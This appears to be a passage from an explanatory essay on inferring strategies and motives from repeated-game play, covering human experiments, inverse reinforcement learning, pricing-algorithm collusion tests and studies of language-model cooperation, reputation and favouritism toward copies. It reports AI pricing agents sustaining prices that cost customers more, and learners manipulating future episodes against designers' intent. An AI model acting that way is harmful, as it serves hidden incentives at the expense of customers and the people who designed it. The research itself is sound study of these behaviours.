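A longer record helps, but players may change how they play partway through. Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, had 188 people play 100 rounds, some with a fixed partner and others with a new one each time. Many of those with fixed partners spent the first 25 rounds trying things out before settling into a pattern. Two of them and their partners then defected for 50 rounds and managed to cooperate only in the last 25. A single set of rates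 for all 100 rounds would not accurately describe their play during either the defection or the cooperation.

Before comparing how people responded, Montero-Porras and colleagues also grouped them by the outcomes they had experienced. Without this step, an analyst could group someone who forgave many defections with someone whose partner never defected.

The same response can also mean different things in different games. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) asked people playing games with and without a known last round what they expected their partners to do. The same history led to different expectations in the two kinds of game, and the same expectation led to different choices, so an analyst who doesn't know the horizon can't safely apply rates from one game to another.

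### Estimating a mix of strategies

Dal Bó and Fréchette used a more formal method in their 2011 experiments. The analyst first lists some candidate strategies. Theirs were always defect, always cooperate, Grim, tit for tat, win-stay-lose-shift, and T2, which punishes a defection for two rounds and then cooperates again.

The method assumes that each player picks one strategy and follows it in every game, apart from occasional errors. Let β be the probability that a player makes the move their strategy prescribes in a given round. If a strategy gets m of the player's moves right and n wrong, the probability of the record under that strategy is βᵐ(1 − β)ⁿ. For the invented record, with β = 0.95, the results are:

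| Strategy | Moves it gets wrong | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0.028 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0.028 |
| Always cooperate | 2 | 0.0015 |
| T2 | 2 | 0.0015 |
| Grim | 7 | 0.0000000006 |
| Always defect | 10 | less than one in a trillion |

Each additional error makes the record 19 times less likely, because 0.95/0.05 = 19. Grim fits the record poorly because it would have defected in every round from the fourth onwards.

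The analyst doesn't know how common each strategy is. Let πₖ be the share of players who use strategy k. The likelihood of the whole data set is

L = ∏ᵢ [ Σₖ πₖ βᵐ⁽ⁱᵏ⁾ (1 − β)ⁿ⁽ⁱᵏ⁾ ],

where m(ik) and n(ik) are the numbers of player i's moves that strategy k gets right and wrong. A computer searches for the shares and the β that make L as large as possible. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023), which applies the method to a different game, calls this a finite-mixture model.

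The shares also help classify individuals. The invented record fits tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift equally well, but if tit for tat is four times as common in the group, the odds are four to one that this player was using it. The classification then depends partly on how other people played.

Dal Bó and Fréchette applied the method to 266 students, using only games that began after each student had made at least 110 choices. The temptation was 50 points, the punishment 25 and the sucker's payoff 12. They varied δ and R, the reward for joint cooperation:

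| | δ = 0.5, R = 32 | δ = 0.5, R = 40 | δ = 0.5, R = 48 | δ = 0.75, R = 32 | δ = 0.75, R = 40 | δ = 0.75, R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 92% | 78% | 53% | 65% | 11% | 0% |
| **Tit for tat** | 8% | 10% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 56% |
| **Grim** | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 12% |
| **Always cooperate** | 0% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 30% | 8% |
| **T2** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
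| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strategies "always defect" and "tit for tat" together account for about 80% of the data. The smaller figures are imprecise; the 27% for Grim, for example, has a standard error of 20 percentage points. The noise estimates imply that players departed from their strategies in 3% to 14% of rounds.

A tit-for-tat player may want the partner's future cooperation or may simply like to reciprocate, so we can't infer the motive from the strategy alone. Across the columns, constant defection falls from 92% to zero as the future becomes more valuable, which suggests that most of these students cooperated because it was in their interest. However, people who like to reciprocate would also cooperate more if they expected others to cooperate more.

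In the same records, students were significantly more likely to open with cooperation after a longer game in four of the six conditions, although game lengths were random and a long game gave them no new information about how long the next would last. With δ = 0.75 and R = 40, each extra round in the previous game raised the chance by about 1.8 percentage points. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that students were adjusting their estimate of how long games last, and so of how much they could gain by cooperating. People who cooperated only out of kindness would have had little reason to cooperate more after a long game.

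### When the true strategy is missing

The method has to divide all players among the strategies on the list, so it assigns anyone who used a different strategy to whichever listed one fits their moves best.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared the strategies estimated from people's play with the strategies those people wrote down. Participants first played normally, then wrote a plan, usually by stating what they would do in round 1 and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. For the next 20 minutes they kept making their own moves and could revise the plan between games. After that, the computer played the plan for them.

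With δ = 0.5 and R = 32, 36% of the plans were missing from the 2011 list. The most common missing plan was suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and then copies the partner. It never cooperates with a partner who always defects or who also uses suspicious tit for tat. Estimates based on the 2011 list had 96% of people always defecting, but Dal Bó and Fréchette found that only 53% had planned to. With δ = 0.75, the estimate was 74%, and 47% had planned to. An analyst relying on these estimates would have classed many people who were willing to reciprocate as unconditional defectors.

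Adding suspicious tit for tat to the list largely solved the problem. Among people whose plans were on the new list, the estimates for δ = 0.5 were 76% constant defection and 24% suspicious tit for tat, compared with 73% and 19% in the written plans. But some plans can't be recovered from moves. In one version of the experiment, 10% of people wrote that they would continue joint cooperation but never start it, which leads them to defect in every round, just as constant defection does.

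The method also distinguished poorly between forms of punishment. With δ = 0.75 and R = 48, 36% of the plans on the list were tit for tat and 41% were Grim, but the estimates were 13% and 56%. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that statistical methods recover strategies fairly well. That seems reasonable for separating cooperators from defectors, but the estimates are a weaker guide to how players would respond if cooperation broke down.

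Inferring strategies more reliably takes more varied histories of play, not just longer ones. In simulations where the opponent cooperated or defected at random, Dal Bó and Fréchette could recover even a single player's strategy, given enough games. Real partners seldom play at random, and their choices reveal less about their strategies the better they cooperate.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) measured how many rounds in their data were informative about players' strategies. They had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with δ = 0.8, most against the language model GPT-5.2 and the rest against another person. All the cooperative strategies they considered prescribe cooperation until someone defects, so only rounds after a defection can show which one a player is using. When people could chat with the model before every round, they cooperated 85% of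 the time and 16% of rounds were informative. Without chat, they cooperated 49% of the time and 46.5% of rounds were informative.

The estimates suggest that people who could chat before every round played differently with the model than with another person. Against the model, 40% cooperated unconditionally and none played tit for tat. Against a person, 15% cooperated unconditionally and 40% played tit for tat. Only the difference in tit for tat is statistically clear. Anwar and Georgalos warn that the figures describe play consistent with each strategy and don't cleanly identify what people would have done after a defection.

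Anwar and Georgalos's estimates for GPT-5.2 show the same problem. They attributed 90% of its play to tit for tat without chat, 47% with one chat before each game and 64% with chat before every round. They don't think the model changed its strategy. Its human partners behaved differently in each version, so its moves provided different evidence about the strategy it was using.

Messages in the log can help fill such gaps, though an analyst shouldn't take them all at face value. In the same experiment, people and the model followed through on 94% to 98% of their conditional promises to cooperate. But they carried out threatened punishments only half the time when a partner's defection called for them.

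A list of candidate strategies based on human play may not fit how machines play. Anwar and Georgalos describe work by Kasberger, Martin, Normann and Werner (2026) on simple learning algorithms that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The algorithms rarely used Grim. They sustained cooperation through win-stay, lose-shift and through a cycling strategy that people hardly ever use. An analyst who considered only the usual human strategies would have misclassified the cycling strategy.

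### Recovering rewards from play

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour and doesn't need a list of strategies. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) applied it to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public-goods games, which are games with a common pot.

Each player's payoff in a round is e − c + μC, where e is the money they start with, c is their contribution and C is the group's total contribution. The multiplier μ is less than 1. If it is 0.4, for instance, a player who contributes one more unit gets back 0.4, so contributing is strictly dominated. But a group of four gets back 1.6 in total from that unit, so everyone does better if everyone contributes than if no one does.

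In the first of two steps, Hausladen and colleagues grouped people whose contributions followed a similar path, even if the changes came at different times. Two people who abruptly stopped contributing, one in round 3 and the other in round 7, could belong to the same group.

The second step treats people as if they learned by Q-learning, a method that stores a value for each action in each situation. After every move, the learner updates the value of the action it took:

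new value = (1 − λ) × old value + λ × (reward + δ × best value available next).

Inverse Q-learning searches for rewards that would explain what people did, whereas ordinary Q-learning uses known rewards to work out what to do. Hausladen and colleagues allowed each person to switch between two reward functions, which they interpreted as an intention to cooperate and an intention to defect.

Hausladen and colleagues recovered familiar types, including people who never contributed and people who nearly always did. They also found 628 "Switchers", or 21.4% of the total, who seemed to change intention almost every other round. Switchers responded less to what others contributed than the other types did, with a correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.41. The researchers argue that a Switcher's defection is often temporary, so a patient partner shouldn't rush to punish it.

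That advice may be sensible, but the evidence that Switchers are a distinct type is less secure. A person who chose at random would also switch about half the time and largely ignore others. The share of Switchers was 41% in games of seven rounds, 34% in games of ten, 10% in games of twenty and zero in games of thirty. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people need time to settle on a strategy. But all the seven-round games came from one study with groups of 10, 40 or 100 people, and that study supplied 456 of the 628 Switchers. In a group of 100, one person's contribution barely changes the average, so there is little point in using it to influence others.

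A reward inferred from play can also wrongly include an incentive that came from future payoffs. With a Grim partner at δ = 0.9, a selfish player who cooperates gives up 2 points now and gains 18 later. An analyst who ignores future payoffs will attribute the 16-point net gain to the present reward and conclude that the player enjoys cooperating.

Giving the model a discount factor doesn't always solve this, because the model also needs to include how the partner would have responded to a defection. If the player never defected, the record contains no evidence about that. An analyst who assumes that the partner would have kept cooperating removes the 18-point future gain from the model. The model can then explain the player's cooperation only by assigning cooperation a higher present reward.

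Hausladen and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.99 for everyone. Their model's description of each situation includes the other group members' average contribution but not the number of rounds left. Suppose someone contributes for eight rounds to encourage the others and stops in round nine because the game is nearly over. This person has followed a single selfish plan, but the model may classify the behavior as a change from a cooperative intention to a defecting one. Hausladen and colleagues did find a group whose contributions started high and then declined, with complete defection mostly near the end. They note that this fits far-sighted free riders who build up cooperation to exploit it later.

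Similar paths of play can come from different motives. One way to tell them apart would be to add the number of remaining rounds to the model. Another would be to estimate rewards from ten-round games and use them to predict play in twenty-round games with the same group size. If the rewards describe lasting goals, they should predict play in the longer games too.

### Forcing a price cut

When the players are programs, an analyst can sometimes force one of them to make an unexpected move and observe how the others respond. This test, called a forced deviation, produces the defection that a cooperative record lacks. Economists have used it to find out whether pricing algorithms keep prices high by responding to price cuts with price wars.

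Suppose two firms have no costs and, as long as both sell something, each sells 12 − 2p + q units, where p is its own price and q is its rival's. If both charge 4, each earns 32 and neither can gain by changing its price alone. If both charge 6, each earns 36. But a firm that cuts its price to 4.5 while its rival stays at 6 earns 40.5, so a firm that sticks to 6 forgoes 4.5 in profit today.

Even so, like the filling station's matching price, 6 isn't strictly dominated, because it would be the firm's best price if the rival charged so much that nobody bought from the rival. If the firms can choose only between 4 and 6, then 6 is strictly dominated, because 4 earns 40 rather than 36 against a rival at 6, and 32 rather than 24 against a rival at 4. Whether a high price is dominated can therefore depend on which prices the analyst allows.

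Now suppose an experimenter makes one firm charge 4.5 for a single round. If both firms then charge 4 for a time before returning to 6, the first firm loses 4 points in each round at 4. At δ = 0.95, the loss from one such round has a present value of 3.8 points, which is less than the 4.5 points the firm gained by cutting its price. The loss from two rounds has a present value of 7.4, so two rounds of punishment are enough to make the price cut unprofitable.

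The experimenter shouldn't treat every price cut by the rival as a punishment. A rival that cares only about today's profit will also respond to a price of 4.5 by cutting its own to about 4.1, because that is its most profitable reply. But if both firms behaved this way, their prices would drift down to 4 and stay there. If prices return to 6, the firms are doing more than maximising today's profit.

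Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Q-learning algorithms with a discount factor of 0.95 chose among 15 prices based on the previous round's prices. They played for hundreds of thousands of rounds with no instruction to cooperate. On average, their profits ended up roughly 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the joint-monopoly level. When the experimenters forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

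The algorithms' response is better evidence than the high prices alone, because it could deter a price cut. It still doesn't show that the threat of a price war led the algorithms to set high prices.

### High prices from incomplete learning

Algorithms can also keep prices high because they have learned too little. Suppose two algorithms choose between prices of 4 and 6, have no memory of past prices and give no weight to future earnings. While both were charging 4, each learned that a price of 4 earns 32. Later, both happened to charge 6 and learned that it earns 36. Each now chooses 6, because neither has learned that 4 would earn 40 while its rival charges 6.

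To correct the error, an algorithm must try 4 again while its rival stays at 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first trial raises its estimate for 4 from 32 to only 32.8, and the estimate takes seven trials to pass 36. If the algorithms experiment less over time, as such programs usually do, they may stop before then. Both firms then make high profits without any threat, although each would earn more today by cutting its price.

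In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) compared algorithms that learn only from the price they charged with algorithms that also calculate what other prices would have earned. When neither kind gave any weight to future profits, the first could reach prices close to the monopoly level, while the second reached competitive prices. Expected punishment can't explain these high prices, because the algorithms placed no value on future profits.

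Other critics reached similar conclusions. Abada and Lambin attribute seemingly collusive outcomes to imperfect exploration rather than to sophisticated algorithms (*Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, 2023). Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel studied how the kind of algorithm that Calvano and colleagues used works, and saw no immediate reason for alarm (*Artificial Collusion*, 2022).

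A forced deviation can separate the two explanations if the experimenter first switches off learning. In the two-price example, an algorithm with no memory would stay at 6 after its rival's price cut, so the cut would be profitable and no threat of retaliation would support the high price. The test can mislead if learning stays on. Each time the rival charges 4, the algorithm earns only 24 at a price of 6, and after four such rounds its estimate for 6 falls below 32. It then switches to 4 because of the lower profits, but the switch looks like retaliation.

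The experimenter should also retrain the algorithms with no weight on future profits, and again with no memory of past prices. If prices stay high in either case, punishment isn't needed to explain them. If they fall, the prospect of future rounds probably matters, though the change may also have affected how well the algorithms learn.

Language models can arrive at high prices without long training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in simulated markets. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions strongly affected how high those prices were. Concern about price wars seemed to contribute to the high prices.

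An agent that avoids a price war to protect its owner's future profits may have the goal its owner intended, but customers still pay more. A competition authority would therefore have reason to object even if the developer found nothing wrong with the agent's goals.

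## Whether language models respond to the prospect of future play

An experimenter can lengthen or shorten a language model's horizon by changing one sentence of its instructions. If the model cooperates for the sake of later rounds, its choices should change when that sentence does. Several groups have tried this, and many models cooperate more when told that a game will continue. It is harder to show that they have worked out that cooperation raises their total payoff.

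### One round or many

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models on the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, the trust game and a three-player public-goods game. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. All had instructions to maximise their own total points. The actions had neutral labels such as A0 and A1 to make the models less likely to recognise a famous game. In the repeated versions, δ was 0.8 and the models saw what happened in the last three rounds.

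To combine the four games, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates:

| Condition | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single encounter | 0.07 |
| Same partner in every round | 0.59 |
| New partner in every round, with the partner's record visible | 0.32 |
| The same, with the records of the partner's earlier partners as well | 0.23 |

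A general habit of cooperating does not easily explain the rise from 0.07 to 0.59, because such a habit would also have appeared in the single encounter. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, did show it there, cooperating about half the time in most of the games. The newer models nearly always defected in the single encounter, whether or not they reasoned first. But all six were following an instruction to be selfish, so the experiment shows how well they pursue points in a repeated game and gives little evidence of what they would pursue without that instruction.

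The average also combines very different results from different games. With the same partner throughout, the models got 77% of the way from joint defection to joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and 89% in the trust game, but only 36% in the traveler's dilemma and 33% in the public-goods game. The trust-game figure is misleading because the average payoff rises whenever the first player invests, even if the second keeps everything. Sharing the returns only moves points from one player to the other. Without the trust game, the three repeated conditions average 0.49, 0.21 and 0.16.

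Models that played with changing partners did badly partly because they gave little reward for a good record. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. If the partner had defected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time. The models also cooperated less when they had extra information about earlier partners, although in theory this information should help because it lets a player tell a justified defection from a selfish one.

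Cooperating with a lasting partner was advantageous. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the better-scoring models became more common, the average payoff rose to 0.99 with a lasting partner but fell to 0.02 in the single encounter. The models' written reasoning also fits an instrumental motive. Another model, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as mostly appealing to the models' own payoffs, and as often considering trust or influence on others in the repeated conditions but hardly ever elsewhere. However, the instructions for the repeated conditions already said that other players would see the models' moves and that this "may influence their decisions", so a model could repeat that point without having worked it out.

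### Three values above the threshold

Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ in the prisoner's dilemma. With their payoffs (T = 3, R = 2, P = 1, S = 0), a player should cooperate with a Grim partner whenever δ is at least 0.5. Each act of cooperation adds exactly one point to the pair's total, so the average payoff gives the rate of cooperation directly:

| δ | Same partner | New partners, record visible | New partners, fuller records | Lowest chance of a Grim partner at which cooperating pays |
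|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 86% | 54% | 47% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 41% | 36% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 84% | 32% | 41% | 11% |

Cooperation with the same partner shows no trend as δ changes. Tewolde and colleagues note that Pal and colleagues (2026) also found that cooperation did not respond to δ in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

All three values of δ are above 0.5, so a selfish player who felt sure of a Grim partner would cooperate at each of them. A model that cooperates whenever it reads that a game is repeated would do the same. The two would differ only at a δ below 0.5, which this experiment did not include, so the results do not establish whether the models ignore the future.

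As the last column shows, a player needs less confidence in its partner as δ rises, which gives some reason to expect cooperation to increase even above the threshold. If the models had been unsure of their partners and had weighed the odds, more of them should have cooperated at 0.9. They didn't, which is evidence against careful calculation, but the evidence is weak because each pairing ran only three times.

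With new partners and simple records, cooperation fell as δ rose, the opposite of what theory predicts. The way Tewolde and colleagues calculated average cooperation may explain part of this. They ran a fixed number of rounds, 15 in the main experiments, instead of ending games at random, and gave later rounds less weight because a game with a random ending would be less likely to reach them. As a result, the first round counts for about 30% of the average at δ = 0.7 but only a little over 10% at δ = 0.9. In the first round nobody has a record, and the models were more willing to cooperate with partners who had none. The average could therefore fall as δ rises even if the models made the same moves at every δ.

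### Raising the chance that the game ends

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, did test a value below the threshold. They entered language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against ten well-known strategies, including tit for tat and Grim. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the models knew the chance that a match would end after each round. Their instructions were to maximise their total score. The two newer models cooperated at these rates:

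| | 10% chance of ending (δ = 0.9) | 25% (δ = 0.75) | 75% (δ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 88% | 87% | 96% |

Gemini's choices are close to what the grim-trigger condition predicts, with high cooperation at the two continuation probabilities above 0.5 and almost none below it. Retaliation can't explain the drop, because when a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, about three-quarters of all moves are first moves, which a player makes before its partner has done anything.

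By contrast, GPT-4o mini never defected first in the 75% tournament, although at that δ defecting yields a higher payoff even against a Grim partner. Successful players gained copies after each phase of the tournament, and unsuccessful ones lost them. GPT-4o mini had no copies left by the third of the five phases, and Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places.

An older pair of models differed in a similar way when the chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%. Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 63% to 47%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and all of these are small models that their makers have since replaced. The contrast between the two companies may not hold for later models. GPT-5.2, for instance, defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single encounters, where GPT-4o often cooperated.

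Payne and Alloui-Cros also collected a short explanation for every move and had two other models classify a tenth of the explanations. In the 75% tournament, 146 of 148 classified explanations from Gemini mentioned how long the match might last, compared with 3 of 10 from GPT-4o mini. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that reasoning about match length helped determine the moves. This is plausible for Gemini, because its explanations and moves changed together.

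A model can mention the horizon without using it. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the game would end, then cooperated to build trust for rounds that would probably never take place. At a 25% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated 63% of the time when its explanation mentioned the horizon and 82% when it didn't, although cooperating is the better choice against a Grim partner at that value. Thinking about the end may have made Gemini defect, or its partner may have defected first and Gemini then mentioned the possible ending as a further reason to retaliate. An experimenter could test this by giving the model the same history with different chances of ending and comparing its next moves.

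### Random and fixed endings

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's experiment on random and known endings with six models. The payoffs were 100, 65, 35 and 10, which put the grim-trigger threshold at about 0.54. Average cooperation was:

| Ending | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Random, δ = 0 | 9% | 33% |
| Random, δ = 0.5 | 27% | 38% |
| Random, δ = 0.75 | 38% | 38% |
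| Known, 1 round | 10% | 16% |
| Known, 2 rounds | 10% | 21% |
| Known, 4 rounds | 21% | 24% |

The models cooperated more under a random ending than under a known one, as people did. But they also cooperated twice as often under a random ending with a continuation probability (δ) of zero as under a known ending after one round, even though both games last a single round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounts for much of the gap. It always cooperated when the prompt gave a zero probability of continuing, but only 37.5% of the time when the prompt specified one round. Zheng and colleagues suggest that wording about the future made the models more cooperative even when no further rounds were possible.

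This also weakens the evidence from Tewolde and colleagues' comparison of single and repeated games, because their two sets of instructions differed in more than the value of δ. Some of the extra cooperation may have come from the description of a repeated game rather than from its incentives. A cleaner comparison would keep the same wording and change only δ.

Two models that reason at length before answering, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, cooperated in fewer than 10% of rounds in every condition. This may have been rational at δ = 0.75, where cooperating is worthwhile with these payoffs only if the chance of a Grim partner is at least 31%. The two models may have assigned this a lower probability, or they may have applied the standard answer for a single round to every game, and their choices alone are not enough to tell which.

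Another complication is that the instructions described each model as an undergraduate at the University of California, Los Angeles, taking part in a research project. A model might treat this as a request to predict what a student would do. Its cooperation would then reflect what it had learned about students, regardless of how it evaluated the payoffs.

### Calculation or a familiar game

A language model could choose a move by calculating what each option would earn, given the payoffs and δ, or by recognising the kind of game and imitating the usual answer. The text that language models learn from contains a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, including the advice to cooperate in long games and defect in short ones. A model that followed this advice without calculating could produce all of Gemini's results in the tournaments.

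Payne and Alloui-Cros doubt that memory explains their results, because the matches had uncertain endings and there was no published record of such models playing one another. The models therefore probably didn't remember a winning strategy for those tournaments, but they could still have used a remembered rule of thumb.

Differences between the games in Tewolde and colleagues' study hint that the models partly imitate their training data. In the traveler's dilemma, if both players are naming $5, either can gain $1 today by naming $4, but then loses $3 in every later round if both drop to $2. Keeping to $5 is therefore worthwhile at any δ above 0.25, a lower threshold than the 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma. Yet the models did far better in the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that it was easier because it is simple or because it appears so often in training data. Simplicity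 alone may explain the gap, since the traveler's dilemma has four prices and requires several steps of reasoning.

A better test would use unfamiliar payoffs and values of δ on both sides of the threshold. Suppose defecting alone pays 10, joint cooperation 6 and cooperating alone 0. In one version joint defection pays 1, and in the other it pays 5. Defecting against a cooperator gains 4 points today in both, but the later punishment is much milder in the second. If the model knows that its partner is a program playing Grim, the best choices are:

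| δ | Joint defection pays 1 (threshold 0.44) | Joint defection pays 5 (threshold 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Defect | Defect |
| 0.6 | Cooperate | Defect |
| 0.95 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The middle row is the important one because a model that simply cooperates in long games and defects in short ones will make the same choice in both columns. To get the whole row right, it must use both δ and the payoffs. The experimenter should also describe the game in an unusual setting, such as two firms sharing a loading bay, and change the numbers between trials so that no single answer becomes familiar.

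A model could fail the test and still have an interest in later points. Most of Duffy and colleagues' human subjects made mistakes against a Grim program even though they earned money for playing well. If a model's instructions told it to collect points, passing the test wouldn't reveal the model's own goals. Learning about those would require testing how the model treats other agents without that instruction.

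Experimenters can also change how the model reasons. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) compares two procedures. In the first, the agent predicts its partner's next move and chooses the best reply to it. In the second, the agent infers its partner's whole strategy and compares plans that extend over later rounds. Kang argues that the first procedure can lead agents to an equilibrium of the single-round game but generally can't sustain cooperation that depends on later payoffs, while the second can. Kang reports that simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games were consistent with this.

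Against a Grim partner, an agent using the first procedure would predict cooperation, see that 5 is more than 3, and defect. If a model follows this procedure correctly and still cooperates, it must be doing so for some reason other than future points. The second procedure makes the agent consider the future, so success with it shows what the model can do with that help rather than how it normally chooses.

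Older work tested learning programs that had no written advice to imitate. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) worried about programs that improve their results by changing the situations they will face later. A system that recommends articles, for example, might change its readers' tastes so that they become easier to please. The paper tested whether a learner would give up reward now to get more in later episodes.

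Suppose one action earns 1 point now, and another earns nothing now but adds 3 points to the next episode. If designers want a learner to focus on the current episode, it should take the 1 point. Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning sometimes failed their tests, and so did meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how a program learns. Both passed once the researchers applied a remedy. Looking ahead counts as failure in these tests because the designers didn't want it, but the same ability allows selfish players to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

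### Whether the agent has a reputation to protect

Even a model that calculates perfectly has no reason to protect a reputation it won't have later. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) state the sceptical view in the title of their paper, *Dissociative Identity: Language Model Agents Lack Grounding for Reputation Mechanisms*. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for lasting identity in AI agents, cites the paper. Unlike people, who usually keep the same name, remember what they did and live with the consequences, a language-model agent may start each session with no memory, run as many copies at once, or return under a new name.

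Memory is the least essential of these. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, the instructions for each decision included the recent history, so the models didn't have to remember it. A platform can store an agent's ratings in the same way. It matters more whether later partners can connect the record to the agent they are dealing with, and whether the agent values what happens to it, or to its owner, as a result.

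*Synergy* (2026), which describes a general-purpose agent for an open network of agents, requires lasting identity so that partners can look at an agent's track record. Without it, "every counterpart is a stranger", and partners have to rely on what agents claim about themselves.

The value of a record depends on how reliably it follows the agent. Suppose an agent plays the usual prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each time, and partners refuse to cooperate with anyone whose record shows an unjustified defection. After each round the record survives with probability r. If it disappears, new partners treat the agent as a newcomer and cooperate with it. The punishment for defecting is the same as a Grim partner's, but it lasts only as long as the record does. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile when

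r × δ ≥ 0.5.

At δ = 0.9, the record must have at least a 56% chance of surviving each round. If half of all records disappear each round, the agent does better by defecting, even though it expects a long game. An owner who can freely rename an agent can make r as low as they like. Partners could respond by refusing to trust newcomers, but that would also hurt honest newcomers.

An agent's record doesn't yet transfer easily between platforms. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes proposals to give agents digital identifiers and credentials that others can verify. According to the paper, it is still unclear whether an agent created on the Agentverse platform could prove its identity and reputation on Amazon's cloud service. An agent might therefore have good reason to protect its rating where it usually works, but no such reason when it deals with strangers elsewhere.

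If a thousand copies of a model share one rating that averages their conduct, a defection by one hardly changes it. A copy that maximizes only its own points will gain from defecting, and the other copies will bear nearly all of the loss. If every copy works for the same owner and maximizes the owner's total, each copy's choice takes the whole loss into account. The owner's reputation can then give even a short-lived copy with no memory a reason to cooperate, provided the copy has information that others will trace its conduct to the owner.

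A new version of the underlying model can also keep the old name. Its partners may then trust it because of choices that an earlier model made, perhaps for different reasons. The new version can lose that trust by defecting, but the earlier model's record is weak evidence of whether the new one will respond to that incentive.

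## Separating motives in language-model agents

*CoopEval* instructed its models to maximise their own points. Perrault and Wilder left the goal open. They let language models choose between earning credits and helping another model, and told them "there is no correct answer". They varied what the model could gain by helping and how closely the other model was related to it.

### Two routes to the same act

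Perrault and Wilder represent the problem as a causal diagram with two paths to a cooperative act. The agent may cooperate because it expects to benefit, or because it values the outcome for the other agent (the "counterparty").

An agent may favour a counterparty that is a copy of itself because it cares more about copies than about strangers, or because favouring them serves its own goals. The second motive is possible because the agent can predict a copy more easily than a stranger, and a copy is more likely to spend resources on ends that the agent shares.

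As a rough model, suppose that helping loses the agent c credits and brings the counterparty b. Let α be the weight the agent gives to the counterparty's credits, as before, and let V be whatever the agent expects to gain later from having helped. The agent helps if

αb + V > c.

If an agent gives up 10 credits so that the counterparty gets 40, then 40α + V must be more than 10, where α is the weight the agent puts on the counterparty's payoff and V is the return it expects, in credits. An agent with α = 0.5 that expects nothing in return will do this, and so will an agent with α = 0 that expects 20 credits back. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary one of α and V while holding the other fixed.

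### Changing one part of the explanation

The simplest way to change what a model expects to gain from helping is to tell it that future partners will see its choice. If it then helps more, reputation is probably part of its reason. This assumes the announcement changes only the expected gain, but the model might also take it as a hint that it ought to be kind. If the model believed the announcement and had room to help more but didn't, it doesn't need a reputational motive to help. It could still have another instrumental reason, such as helping a counterparty that shares its goals.

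An experimenter can also let the model give away something that is hard to repay or reinvest. A counterparty might later return credits or spend them on a shared goal, but it is harder to do either with a pleasant task. If a model takes on work it dislikes so that the counterparty gets a pleasant task, it therefore has less to gain, and concern for the counterparty becomes a better explanation. The model must really prefer one task to the other and think the counterparty does too. If the model refuses, it may not care about the counterparty, may not care enough to do the extra work, or may doubt that the counterparty would like the task.

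To change α instead, Perrault and Wilder told some models that the counterparty was their "continuation" and others that it was a "fork" of them. In both cases it had the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the same context (the text the model has in front of it). If the two descriptions imply the same benefits, a model that treats a continuation and a fork differently must be responding to how close the relationship sounds. A model that treats them alike might care about both, care about neither, or help both for instrumental reasons.

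Another comparison makes cooperating with copies more valuable. Suppose a chooser can take 10 credits or give the other model 40, and each copy of a model is the chooser half the time. The copies average 5 credits a round if they all take and 20 if they all give. A model that expects its copies to choose as it does should give to them, even if it cares only about its own average. If it doesn't, it may not have reasoned this way, or it may have misunderstood which average counts.

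Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, infer both an agent's own rewards and its altruism from its behaviour. They find that placing agents in varied groups lets them separate the two reliably. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) used a repeated public-goods game to examine whether a partner's identity affects cooperation between language models.

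### Credits, upkeep and shutdown

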